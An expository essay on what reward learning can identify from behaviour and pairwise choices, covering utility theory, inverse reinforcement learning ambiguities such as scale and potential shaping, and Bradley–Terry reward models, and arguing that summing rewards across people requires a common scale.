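# Adding up inferred rewards: what reward learning identifies, and why a sum across people or agents needs a common scale

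## Rewards, utilities and what it means to identify one

Reward learning is a field of machine learning in which researchers infer, from people's behaviour, a set of numbers that represent what those people want. They usually do this because many tasks are a series of decisions that should maximise some quantity, and for most real tasks nobody can write that quantity down well enough by hand. Researchers estimate it either from demonstrations by someone who does the task well (inverse reinforcement learning) or from a person's choices between pairs of examples.

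Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of an inferred reward. An engineer can use it to train a machine to imitate the demonstrator, in which case the reward can misdescribe the demonstrator's motives as long as it improves the imitation. It can also be used to learn what the person actually prefers, which requires an accurate description. Adding up several people's rewards to find what is best for them together is a use of the second kind, and it also requires different people's rewards to be on a common scale. That scale is hard to establish, for reasons that depend on what the numbers represent and how far the data determine them.

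### Decisions over time

The standard model of a decision problem that unfolds in steps is the Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build it from six parts: a set of states, which are the situations that can arise; a set of actions open to the agent, the person or machine that decides; the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action; the probabilities of the starting states; a reward function, which gives a number to each step (state, action, next state); and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later. A policy is a rule for picking an action, possibly at random, in each state. The return is the discounted total of rewards along one course of events:

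return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An optimal policy takes only actions that give the highest expected return, where "expected" means averaged over whatever chance may bring.

A man comes home every evening to a kitchen that is either dirty or clean, and he can wash up or rest. Washing up turns a dirty kitchen into a clean one, and for simplicity we assume that a clean kitchen stays clean. Washing up has reward −2, resting in a clean kitchen 1, and resting in a dirty one 0. If the kitchen is dirty tonight and the discount factor γ is 0.9, washing up and then resting every evening after gives a return of −2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 7, while always resting gives 0, so he washes up. With γ = 0.5, the same rewards give −2 + 1 = −1 for washing up, so he rests.

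An observer who sees him wash up learns only a little about his rewards. Doubling them all, to −4 and 2, makes the comparison 14 against 0, so he still washes up. Adding 5 to the reward of every evening raises the value of each policy by 50 (5 divided by 1 − γ), so the gap stays at 7.

The second of these changes leaves behaviour alone here only because the evenings never end. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that reward functions that differ by a constant can have different optimal policies when the agent's own actions decide when a task stops. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for each minute an errand lasts. Leaving discounting aside, a three-minute errand totals −3 and a ten-minute one −10, so the agent hurries. Add 2 to every minute and the totals become 3 and 10, so the agent dawdles. Adding a constant to the whole return never changes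 which policy is optimal, but adding one to each step can, unless every course of events has the same number of steps or never ends.

### Utility from gambles

Economists faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained a machine on rewards. Early in the twentieth century the ordinalists, Vilfredo Pareto among them, argued that choices reveal only an order of preference. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk might have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the three drinks, but 100, 0 and −8 would fit those choices just as well. If choices revealed only an order, telling a person to maximise expected utility would make no sense, since which gamble has the higher expectation would depend on which set of numbers one chose.

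Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by looking at choices between gambles. John von Neumann later rediscovered the method and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose we set the utility of milk at 0 and that of tea at 1. Any two numbers would do, as long as tea has the larger. We then offer the person a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives tea with some probability and milk otherwise, and vary the probability until she is indifferent. That probability is the utility of coffee, so if she is indifferent when the gamble gives tea one time in five, coffee has utility 1/5. For a drink she likes better than tea, such as hot chocolate, we compare tea for certain with a gamble between that drink and milk. If she is indifferent when the gamble is a coin flip, then 1 = ½ × U(chocolate), and chocolate has utility 2.

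The method works only if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, which von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out. She must be able to rank any two gambles, or be indifferent between them, and her rankings must not be circular. If she ranks coffee between tea and milk, she must rank some gambles between tea and milk above coffee and some below it. Mixing the same third prize, with the same probability, into two gambles must not reverse her ranking of them. And she must care only about the final chances of each prize, not about how many draws it takes to get there. These conditions are demanding. A person who likes tea better than coffee, but would choose coffee over every gamble between tea and milk, breaks one of them, and the procedure finds no number for her coffee. Skalse and Abate remark that people are often sensitive to risk in ways that most work on inverse reinforcement learning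 leaves out.

For a person who does meet the conditions, the numbers are fixed except for the two arbitrary ones at the start. In other words, utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation: one may multiply it by any positive number (the scale) and add any constant (the offset). Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a proof that fits in a few lines. Let U and V be two utility functions for the same preferences over gambles, let x be better than y, and let z lie between them. There is some probability λ at which the person is indifferent between z and a gamble that gives x with probability λ and y otherwise. Since U values a gamble at its expectation,

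λ = (U(z) − U(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)).

But her indifference is a fact about her, and V has to respect it as well, so V(z) = λV(x) + (1 − λ)V(y). Put the expression for λ into this equation and it becomes V(z) = aU(z) + b, with

a = (V(x) − V(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)) and b = V(y) − aU(y).

The scale a is positive because both functions assign x a higher value than y. The same reasoning applies when z is better than x or worse than y.

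Temperature behaves in the same way. Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32, and both scales describe the same weather. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so the ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and it is still twice in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18).

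The forum post *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example with three possible states of the world, X, Y and Z. The utility function u assigns them 0, 1 and 3, and w assigns them −1, 1 and 5. Because w = 2u − 1, both functions rank all gambles in the same order, so choices between gambles can't distinguish them. For example, a coin flip between X and Z has a higher expected utility than Y under both functions, 1.5 against 1 under u and 2 against 1 under w.

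If the outcomes are whole courses of events, the return can serve as the agent's utility function, and Skalse and colleagues model preferences between gambles over such courses this way. But some natural patterns of preference correspond to no reward function, as Skalse and Abate mention.

### What "identified up to" means

Any data source can be treated as a function that takes each possible reward function and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. In Skalse and colleagues' central definition, the data determine the reward function up to a set of transformations if two reward functions produce the same data exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other. Transformations in the set therefore leave the data unchanged, and any other change to the reward function alters the data. For instance, choices between gambles over whole courses of events determine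 the return up to positive affine transformations. They determine the underlying reward function up to positive scaling, potential shaping (which shifts reward between steps), and arbitrary changes to steps that can never occur.

All of this assumes perfect data and a correct model of how the person's rewards produce her behaviour, so more data will not shrink the set of rewards that fit that behaviour.

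Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is used for. Skalse and colleagues point out that if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result, there is no reason to find out which one is true. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study rewards that attach to states, in problems without an end. They prove that rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to all of them leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment one could build on those states. For example, subtracting 1 from the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which has the same optimal policies. Amin and Singh therefore call this ambiguity superficial, and count an algorithm as successful if it finds any reward function that differs from the true one only in these ways. This seems right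 for a single agent, but it is much less clear that one may ignore differences in scale when adding the rewards of two agents.

### Which statements survive a change of scale

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, judge whether a statement about measurements makes sense by asking which parts of the scale are arbitrary. Counting involves no arbitrary choice. Weight has an arbitrary unit, so "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear meaning until someone names the unit, while "Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen" makes sense without one. Ordinary temperature scales have an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero, and Suppes and Zinnes put the economists' cardinal utility in the same class.

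A statement is meaningful if its truth value stays the same under every permitted transformation of every scale it involves. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes this formulation from the mathematician Roberts, who traces it to Suppes. *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* applies the test to a hypothesis that looks scientific. A psychologist has a new test whose scores only rank people, and supposes that whoever has the lower ratio of score to age also has the lower IQ. Suppose one subject is 7 years old with a score of 3, another is 12 with a score of 7, and the first has the higher IQ. The ratios are 3/7 and 7/12, so the first subject has the lower ratio but the higher IQ, and the hypothesis is false. But changing the 3 to a 6 would still rank the two subjects the same way, and the first subject would then have the higher ratio as well as the higher IQ.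 The hypothesis would now hold for this pair, so its truth value depends on an arbitrary choice of scores and it fails the test.

Now for two people, Ann and Ben, and four plans that would affect them both. A researcher has recorded many choices by each of them between pairs of plans, and has fitted rewards to each person's choices separately, with these results:

| Plan | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
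| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 |

The unit in each column is that person's own choice noise. People do not always choose the same way twice, and the researcher assumes that the chance of choosing X over Y is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(X) − r(Y)))), where r is the reward and β measures how steady the person's choices are. (The inverse of β is the temperature, and a higher temperature means more random choices.) Setting β to 1 separately for Ann and for Ben fixes the units, so a difference of 1 means that the person picks the better plan about 73 per cent of the time. Ann picks B over D about 95 per cent of the time, and Ben does so about 52 per cent of the time.

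"Ann prefers A to B" passes the test. Her rewards for A and B are 5 and 3, and 5a + b is greater than 3a + b for any positive a. It would pass even if the data gave only her ranking.

The claim "Ann's gain from B to A is larger than her gain from C to B" is false, since the gains are 2 and 3. It is still meaningful, because the offset cancels out of each gain and the scale multiplies both by the same positive number a, and 2a is never greater than 3a. Passing this test shows only that the claim has a definite truth value, not that it is true. If the researcher had known only Ann's ranking, rewards of 5, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would have fit equally well. The gains would then have been 4 and 1, making the claim true, so the ranking alone doesn't settle whether the claim is true or false.

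The model's predicted choices don't determine whether Ann gains more than Ben, because their rewards are on separate scales and nothing so far ties the two together. Suppose the change from D to B is worth 3 to Ann and 0.1 to Ben. If we multiply Ben's column by 100 and divide his β by 100, the model predicts the same choices from him, but his gain becomes 10, which is more than Ann's.

Whether a claim is meaningful depends on which transformations are permitted, and a further assumption can rule some of them out. If Ann's and Ben's utilities had to share one scale, which welfare economists call unit comparability, any rescaling would multiply both columns by the same factor a. The gains would stay at 3a and 0.1a, so the claim about gains would be meaningful. "Ann is better off than Ben under plan B" would still not be meaningful, because each column could be shifted by its own constant.

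Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, disputes the test's authority because any unambiguous statement that fails it can be repaired by writing out the constants that depend on the choice of scale. For example, "Measured in each person's own choice noise, Ann gains more than Ben" is true whatever units one uses afterwards. But the repaired sentence means that Ann picks B over D more reliably than Ben does, and whether that has anything to do with which of them benefits more is a separate question. *Measured Inference* attributes to Marcus-Roberts and Roberts the milder view that one may calculate whatever one likes, but only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest. On that view, one may add Ann's column to Ben's, but it is difficult to say what the total measures.

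Some comparisons between the plans need no common scale. Ann and Ben both prefer B to D, and no rescaling of either column changes that. But Ann's favourite is A, which Ben ranks last, and Ben's favourite is C, which is worth no more to Ann than D. Both rank B second. Which plan is best for the two of them together?

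## What can be inferred from watching an agent act

The researcher who fitted Ann's and Ben's rewards could offer them plans and record their choices, but often this isn't possible. A zoologist can only watch an animal, and a company building a self-driving car may have only recordings of people driving. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from such behaviour. The researcher knows the environment, meaning every part of the decision problem except the rewards, or estimates it from the recordings. She sees the agent's policy and looks for a reward function under which an agent would follow it.

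To infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, an observer must assume something about how rewards produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a behavioural model. The simplest model is that the agent acts optimally, and most others add some noise. The noise helps because how often the agent takes the second-best action shows how close that action is in value to the best one.

### An optimal policy on its own

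Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem formally in 2000, worked out which rewards fit an optimal policy when rewards attach to states. Amin and Singh restate their condition in one line. Let R be the list of rewards, P_π the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a the matrix for an agent that takes action a in every state. The policy is optimal exactly if, for every action a,

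(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected return from each state for an agent that follows the policy. So the condition requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action leads to. Setting every reward to zero satisfies the condition, since both sides are then zero and every policy, including the observed one, is equally good.

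Amin and Singh point out that further observations never rule out the all-zero reward. An algorithm that always recognised an indifferent agent would get some other agents wrong, because an indifferent agent can behave exactly like one with preferences. They therefore let an algorithm give any answer when the true rewards are all equal. Alternatively, we can assume that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Then, if it never takes some action, that action must be worse than the ones it does take, which rules out the all-zero reward.

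Even without the zero solution, many reward functions fit the same behavior. For example, a reward of 1 for every action the agent takes and 0 for every other action makes the observed policy optimal, whatever the agent wants. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention a similar construction in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

Behaviour also leaves much more undetermined than scale, offset and shaping. Suppose the man with the dirty kitchen has his old rewards (−2 for washing up, 1 for resting in a clean kitchen, 0 for resting in a dirty one), a discount factor of 0.9, and a third option, eating out, which leaves the kitchen dirty. If eating out has reward 0.5, then eating out every evening returns 5, against 7 for washing up tonight. If it has reward −20, it returns −200. He washes up in both cases, so an observer cannot tell which reward function he has. But if the water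 were cut off, he would eat out in the first case and rest in the dirty kitchen in the second. No rescaling, constant or shaping turns one reward function into the other, because all of these preserve the order between eating out and resting.

Skalse and colleagues describe all the reward functions that have the same optimal policies as a given one. These are exactly the functions that can be built by choosing any number Ψ(s) as the value of being in each state s, and then setting the rewards to fit. For each optimal action, the expected reward plus the expected discounted Ψ of the next state must equal Ψ(s). For every other action, that total must be lower. From an optimal policy we learn only which actions are best, not how much better they are than the others.

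### Why potential shaping cancels out

Potential shaping is a small part of this set, but unlike most of the rest it survives when the data improve. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward of each step, where Φ is any function that gives a number to each state. Written out, the return becomes

[r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁). The second contains −Φ(s₁), which the γ in front turns into −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens between each later pair of adjacent brackets. After n steps, the only Φ terms left are −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ).

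Suppose a task has two steps with rewards 0 and 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Let Φ be 9 in the middle state and 0 at the start and end. The first reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1, and the second becomes 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = 1. Most of the reward has moved to the first step, but the return is still 8.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 9.

If Φ were 5 at the start, the first reward would be 3.1 and the return 4, which is 5 lower. This wouldn't change the agent's preferences, because every course of events from that start loses the same 5. If Φ were instead 20 at the end, the return would rise to 25.2, and the agent would have a new reason to prefer this ending to others. The definition therefore requires Φ to be 0 wherever a task ends. In a task that never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 anyway.

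So from any state s, shaping lowers the return of everything the agent could do by Φ(s), and the comparison between its actions stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. (In a sum over several people, it shifts totals in the same way, which makes it less troublesome than scale.)

Shaping can still change what an agent seems to want. If Φ is 10 when the kitchen is clean and 0 when it is dirty, washing up now has reward −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, and resting has reward 0 in either kitchen. The original rewards describe a man who dislikes washing up and likes a clean kitchen, while the new ones describe a man who loves washing up and doesn't care about the result, yet both men behave identically. Their behavior differs once a researcher adds to both reward functions a machine that cleans the kitchen without any effort from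 him, as an action with reward 0. The machine is worth 9 under the original rewards, so he uses it, but it is worth 0 under the shaped ones, so he keeps washing up by hand.

This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which holds if the same Φ is added to every step, including steps that use the machine. Those steps would then have a shaped reward of 9. But a researcher who inferred the shaped rewards from behaviour cannot tell which Φ they contain.

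### Agents with some noise

Cao and colleagues study agents that maximise the return plus a bonus for spreading their choices. In each state the bonus is a number T, the temperature, times the entropy of the agent's choice, which is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and largest if it is equally likely to take any action. (T is the inverse of the β that measures how steady Ann's and Ben's choices are.) Let f(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, V(s) the best value the agent can expect from s with bonuses included, and P(s′ | s, a) the chance that a leads to s′. The agent then takes action a with probability

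π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / T), where Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

An action's Q is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If one action's Q is 1 higher than another's and T is 1, the agent takes the first action about 2.7 times as often as the second.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that econometricians reached the same formula by a different route. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random amount that only the agent sees. If those amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are the same. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish an agent that likes variety from one that always takes the best action for reasons we can't see.

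Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the formula in Cao and colleagues' first theorem:

f(s, a) = T log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

For any function v, there is exactly one reward function f for which an agent has policy π and value function v. To prove this, Cao and colleagues substitute f into the equation for the agent's true value function and look at the state where the true value exceeds v by the most. That excess is no larger than γ times itself, so it can't be positive, because γ is below 1. The same argument, applied to the state where the true value falls furthest below v, rules out a shortfall.

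The last two terms of the formula are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over next states. They are the only part of the reward that the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy determines k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the action probabilities add up to 1, which leaves n free numbers, one per state.

Suppose the man now has only two options in a dirty kitchen, washing up and resting, and he washes up on 53 per cent of evenings. With T = 1 and γ = 0.9, all of these rewards fit:

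| Value given to a dirty kitchen | Value given to a clean kitchen | Washing up | Resting, dirty | Resting, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.76 | 0 |
| 7.63 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.63 | 10 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The first row describes a man who gives no thought to tomorrow and finds washing up slightly less unpleasant than sitting in the dirt. Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. All three rows have the same gap in Q between washing up and resting. This gap is T times the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities, about 0.13. We cannot tell from his behaviour how much of it comes from tonight and how much from later evenings.

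The gap is measured in units of T, so the scale of the rewards depends on T. Multiplying T, f and v in the formula by the same positive number c multiplies every term by c and leaves π unchanged. For example, rewards of −4, 2 and 0 with a temperature of 2 give the same 53 per cent as −2, 1 and 0 with a temperature of 1. A man who washes up on about half of his evenings may care little about the kitchen, or he may care a great deal and choose carelessly. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the temperature, and Kang sets it to 1 by convention. In both cases, the size of the inferred rewards depends on the assumed temperature.

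### Two discount factors or two environments

Cao and colleagues' second theorem shows how to remove the other ambiguity. The man's true rewards are −2, 1 and 0, with T = 1. Suppose he spends part of the year in a flat he expects to leave soon, where his discount factor is 0.5 and he washes up on 22 per cent of evenings when the kitchen is dirty. An observer who knows both discount factors and both policies can derive a formula for each of the three rewards from each policy. Because the rewards are the same in both places, she can set the two formulas for each reward equal.

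That makes three equations with four unknowns, the values of a dirty and a clean kitchen in each place. The equations leave one unknown free but fix the difference between the values at home, where a dirty kitchen is worth 2.37 less than a clean one. She can put any pair of values with that difference into the formula and get rewards of −2, 1 and 0, all shifted by the same constant. If she sets the value of the clean kitchen to 0, for instance, she gets −3, 0 and −1.

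Behaviour in the second flat also distinguishes a man who loves washing up from one who does it to have a clean kitchen. With rewards of 7, 0 and 0, the man who loves washing up would do it on 97 per cent of dirty evenings there. When the future counts for less, a man who wants a clean kitchen washes up less often, but one who enjoys the task carries on.

The general case works the same way. Two policies give nk equations in 2n unknowns, and a difference in transition probabilities can help identify the reward just as a difference in discount factors can. Cao and colleagues call a pair of problems value-distinguishing if the equations determine at least one of the two value functions up to a constant. The reward is then identified up to a constant, provided that some reward fits both policies. They warn that if the two problems are almost alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small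 errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the rewards.

The second flat doesn't help determine the scale. If the observer had assumed a temperature of 2 in both places, every term in her equations would have doubled. She would have found −4, 2 and 0 plus a constant, with an equally good fit. Amin and Singh, who assume optimal agents and rewards that attach to states, reach a seemingly weaker conclusion, that a small number of well-chosen environments identifies the reward up to scale and a constant if the observer can set the transition probabilities as she likes. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise model. Their result has one less unknown because they took the temperature as given.

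### Filling the gap by assumption

Researchers often can't observe an agent in a second environment, so they add assumptions instead. Econometricians usually assume that some action in each state has a known reward. In Rust's model of when a bus company replaces an engine, that action is the replacement, because its cost is specified in the model, not estimated. Kang presents the proof, which goes back to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, that the rest of the reward function then follows from the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

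Kang calls the assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, which is right for predicting behaviour in the setting the data came from. In other settings, the assumption is harmless only if it is true. If an observer of the man in the kitchen assumes that resting always has reward 0, she gets the second row of the table, the man who loves washing up, and predicts 97 per cent for the second flat when the true figure is 22 per cent. The assumption also leaves the scale open, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number keeps the reward for resting at 0.

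Another common assumption is that rewards depend on the state alone. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which this assumption identifies the reward up to a constant. The condition fails, for example, if the agent must alternate between two groups of states, such as day and night. Adding a number c to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting c/γ from every night-time state then leaves behaviour unchanged. Starting by day, the agent gains c and then loses γ × c/γ = c, so the changes cancel out.

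Machine-learning researchers have also tried to learn the split between reward and potential from the data. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a program is trained to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a learner's, while the learner is trained to imitate the expert. The program scores each step with a formula that includes a separate term for the potential. Kang calculates that if training succeeds completely, the score equals log π(a | s), the log of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, which can be computed directly from how often the expert takes each action. Turning that into a reward requires four further conditions, including that rewards depend only on the state and that each action has a predictable outcome.

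### What each kind of observation leaves open

So far the rewards have depended on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues also let them depend on the next state, S′, which is natural when an action can turn out well or badly. This adds an ambiguity they call S′-redistribution. If a person who applies for a job has an even chance of getting it, rewards of 4 for success and 0 for failure average 2, as do rewards of 10 and −6, or 2 and 2. Only the average affects her decision to apply, so she makes the same decision in all three cases.

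With this included, their results for observed behaviour are as follows.

| What the observer has | What stays open, besides the true reward |
|---|---|
| The expected return of each action in each state, in numbers | S′-redistribution |
| The policy of a noisy agent whose temperature she knows | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Recordings of such an agent | The same, and any change to steps the agent can never reach |
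| The policy of an optimal agent that takes every optimal action sometimes | Any change that leaves the optimal actions as they are |
| Recordings of such an agent | The same, and nearly any change in states it never visits |

The last row includes the word "nearly" because rewards in unvisited states must not be so high that the agent would do better to go there. The "noisy agent" in the second row covers two models. The agent of Cao and colleagues accounts for its own future noise, while the Boltzmann-rational agent chooses noisily now but values each action as if it would act optimally from then on. Observing either one leaves the same ambiguity about the reward.

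An engineer can still compute an optimal policy for the environment in which she made the observations, because every reward function that fits them gives the same one. In a new environment, these reward functions may give different optimal policies. Suppose that the job applicant's chance rises to 90 per cent. The average reward for applying is now 3.6 under the first pair of rewards, 8.4 under the second and 2 under the third. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose consequences differ between the two environments and any average reward we choose, some reward function that fits the old data gives the action that average in the new environment.

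This also limits the two-environment theorem, which assumes that the reward for each action is the same in both environments. If rewards depend on the next state, changing the transition probabilities changes an action's average reward, so the observer can no longer equate her reward formulas for the two environments. Using two discount factors with the same transition probabilities avoids this problem but still identifies only the average rewards.

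Skalse and colleagues also compare kinds of data by which reward functions they leave possible. If each of two kinds rules out something the other does not, using both always narrows the set. For instance, the expected returns of actions exclude shaping but not S′-redistribution, while the returns of individual courses of events exclude S′-redistribution but not all shaping. Most kinds of behaviour in a single environment leave similar ambiguities, though, so combining them gains little. Comparisons between courses of events can narrow the set more.

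Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend these results to tasks of fixed length with infinitely many states and actions, such as the positions and movements of a robot arm. For a noisy agent whose temperature the observer knows, a change to the reward leaves the agent's behaviour the same if and only if it consists of shaping and changes to events that have probability zero. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. However, their measure of error gives no weight to changes that don't affect behaviour, so an estimate can have almost no error by this measure and still contain any amount of shaping.

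### Several agents in one game

Ann and Ben may also share an environment and affect each other's results. The standard model is a Markov game, in which the next state and each player's reward depend on what everyone does. An observer usually assumes the players are in equilibrium, meaning that each one's policy is a best reply to the others'.

The theorems above concern a single agent, but they also apply to each player in turn. If Ben's policy is fixed, Ann faces an ordinary decision problem in which Ben is part of the environment, and the chance of each next state is averaged over his possible actions. If both players are noisy, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives Ann's rewards using her own temperature and any choice of value function, and the same goes for Ben.

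The observer learns less about each player than about someone acting alone, because Ann's behaviour depends only on her average reward over Ben's actions. Suppose Ben washes up on half of all evenings, and Ann decides without knowing what he will do. Washing up might have reward 4 for her when he joins in and 0 when he doesn't, or the other way round. The average is 2 in both cases, so she behaves the same. If Ben then starts washing up every evening, her reward for washing up is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. With two states and two actions for each player, Ann's reward function has eight numbers, but her policy gives the observer only two. If she acted alone, her reward function would have four numbers and her policy would still give two. Watching Ann when Ben behaves differently helps in the same way as watching her in a second environment.

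But however long we watch Ann and Ben together, we can't learn how their reward scales compare. Multiplying Ann's rewards and her temperature by 10 doesn't change her best replies or Ben's, so the equilibria and any record of their play stay the same.

The concessions people make to each other don't show who cares more. If Ann does Ben's share of the washing up and he drives her to work in return, the bargain suggests that Ann wants the lift more than she minds the extra washing up, and that Ben would rather drive her than do his share. Each comparison is between two things that matter to the same person.

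## What can be inferred from pairwise choices

An observer sees only the decisions that happen to come up. The man with the dirty kitchen may never have to choose between paying a cleaner and eating out, so watching him may not show which he prefers. A researcher who can talk to him can offer him that choice, and repeat it many times. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn about people's preferences this way, by having someone read two answers to the same request and pick the better one.

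### The Bradley–Terry model

The rewards for Ann and Ben came from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Writing T for the temperature (the inverse of β), the chance that a person picks X over Y is

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y)) / T)).

If X and Y have equal rewards, the chance of picking X is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as X's reward rises further above Y's. We can also work backwards from choices to rewards. The odds of picking X are P / (1 − P), and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, equals (r(X) − r(Y)) / T. Ann picks A over B 88 per cent of the time, so her odds of picking A are about 7.4 to 1 and her log-odds are 2.

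The formula follows from an account of choice that economists call random utility. Each time Ann considers a plan, her impression of it is its reward plus a random error, and she picks the plan with the higher impression. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out the derivation. Let μ be r(X) − r(Y), and suppose that her impression of X minus her impression of Y follows a logistic distribution, a bell-like curve, with mean μ and spread s. (Independent Gumbel errors on the two plans, like those in the econometricians' models, produce this distribution.) The chance that the difference is z or less is then 1 / (1 + e^(−(z − μ)/s)). She picks Y when the difference is below 0, which has probability 1 / (1 + e^(μ/s)). She therefore picks X with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−μ/s)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with s in place of T. The last step of the paper's derivation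 sets s to 1.

Developers use the same formula to train reward models for language models. A reward model is a neural network that takes in a request and an answer and outputs one number. They usually start from a copy of the language model and add a final layer that produces the number. For each recorded choice they compute the loss

−log(1 / (1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))),

and they adjust the network to make the average loss as small as possible. If the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer scores 2 lower it is 2.13. T doesn't appear in the loss, which amounts to setting it to 1.

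### The free offsets

Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 10 to all of Ann's rewards changes none of the predicted choices. Researchers therefore pick an offset by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) ranks students' essays from teachers' comparisons and requires the scores to add up to 0. Under that convention, Ann's rewards for the four plans become 3, 1, −2 and −2.

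When options fall into groups that are never compared with each other, each group has its own free offset. Suppose Ann compares two pancake recipes and, separately, two poems, and her choices put one recipe 2 above the other and one poem 1 above the other. Rewards of 2 and 0 for the recipes fit her choices whether the poems get 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the usual data set as a list of triples, each made up of a context, a preferred response and a rejected response to the same context. Responses to different contexts are never compared in such data, so a thousand contexts leave a thousand free offsets.

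A trained reward model nevertheless gives every answer a definite score, because one network scores all the requests. How high the poems score relative to the recipes depends on how the network was initialised and how it generalises, since the choices in the data give no information about it. This offset does no harm when the task is to find the best answer to a given request, because it is then a case of potential shaping in a single-step task, with the request as the starting state. But the choices do not support a claim that one poem is better than some recipe. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* makes the related criticism that such scores offer no reliable threshold for an acceptable answer. It proposes labelling some of the data "good", "normal" or "bad", which adds information that comparisons do not contain.

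### Reward divided by temperature

Rewards also appear in the formula only as r/T. Ann has log-odds of 2 for A over B, so her gain from B to A is 2 times her temperature. Ben picks C over B 75 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.1, so his gain from B to C is 1.1 times his temperature.

| Temperature | Ann's gain from B to A | Ben's gain from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
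| 10 | 20 | 11 |

Every entry in Ann's column predicts the same choices from her, and the same is true of Ben's column. Knowing Ann's temperature also doesn't help us infer Ben's, so any entry in her column can be paired with any entry in his. A researcher who sets T to 1 for both is choosing to express Ann's gains in units of Ann's choice noise and Ben's in units of Ben's, which doesn't reveal how large their gains are.

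Collecting more choices doesn't separate the reward gap from β. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calculates how much a single choice reveals about the two jointly. Each choice carries information only about their product, so if we raise the gap by a tenth and lower β to keep the product the same, the model fits the data exactly as well as before.

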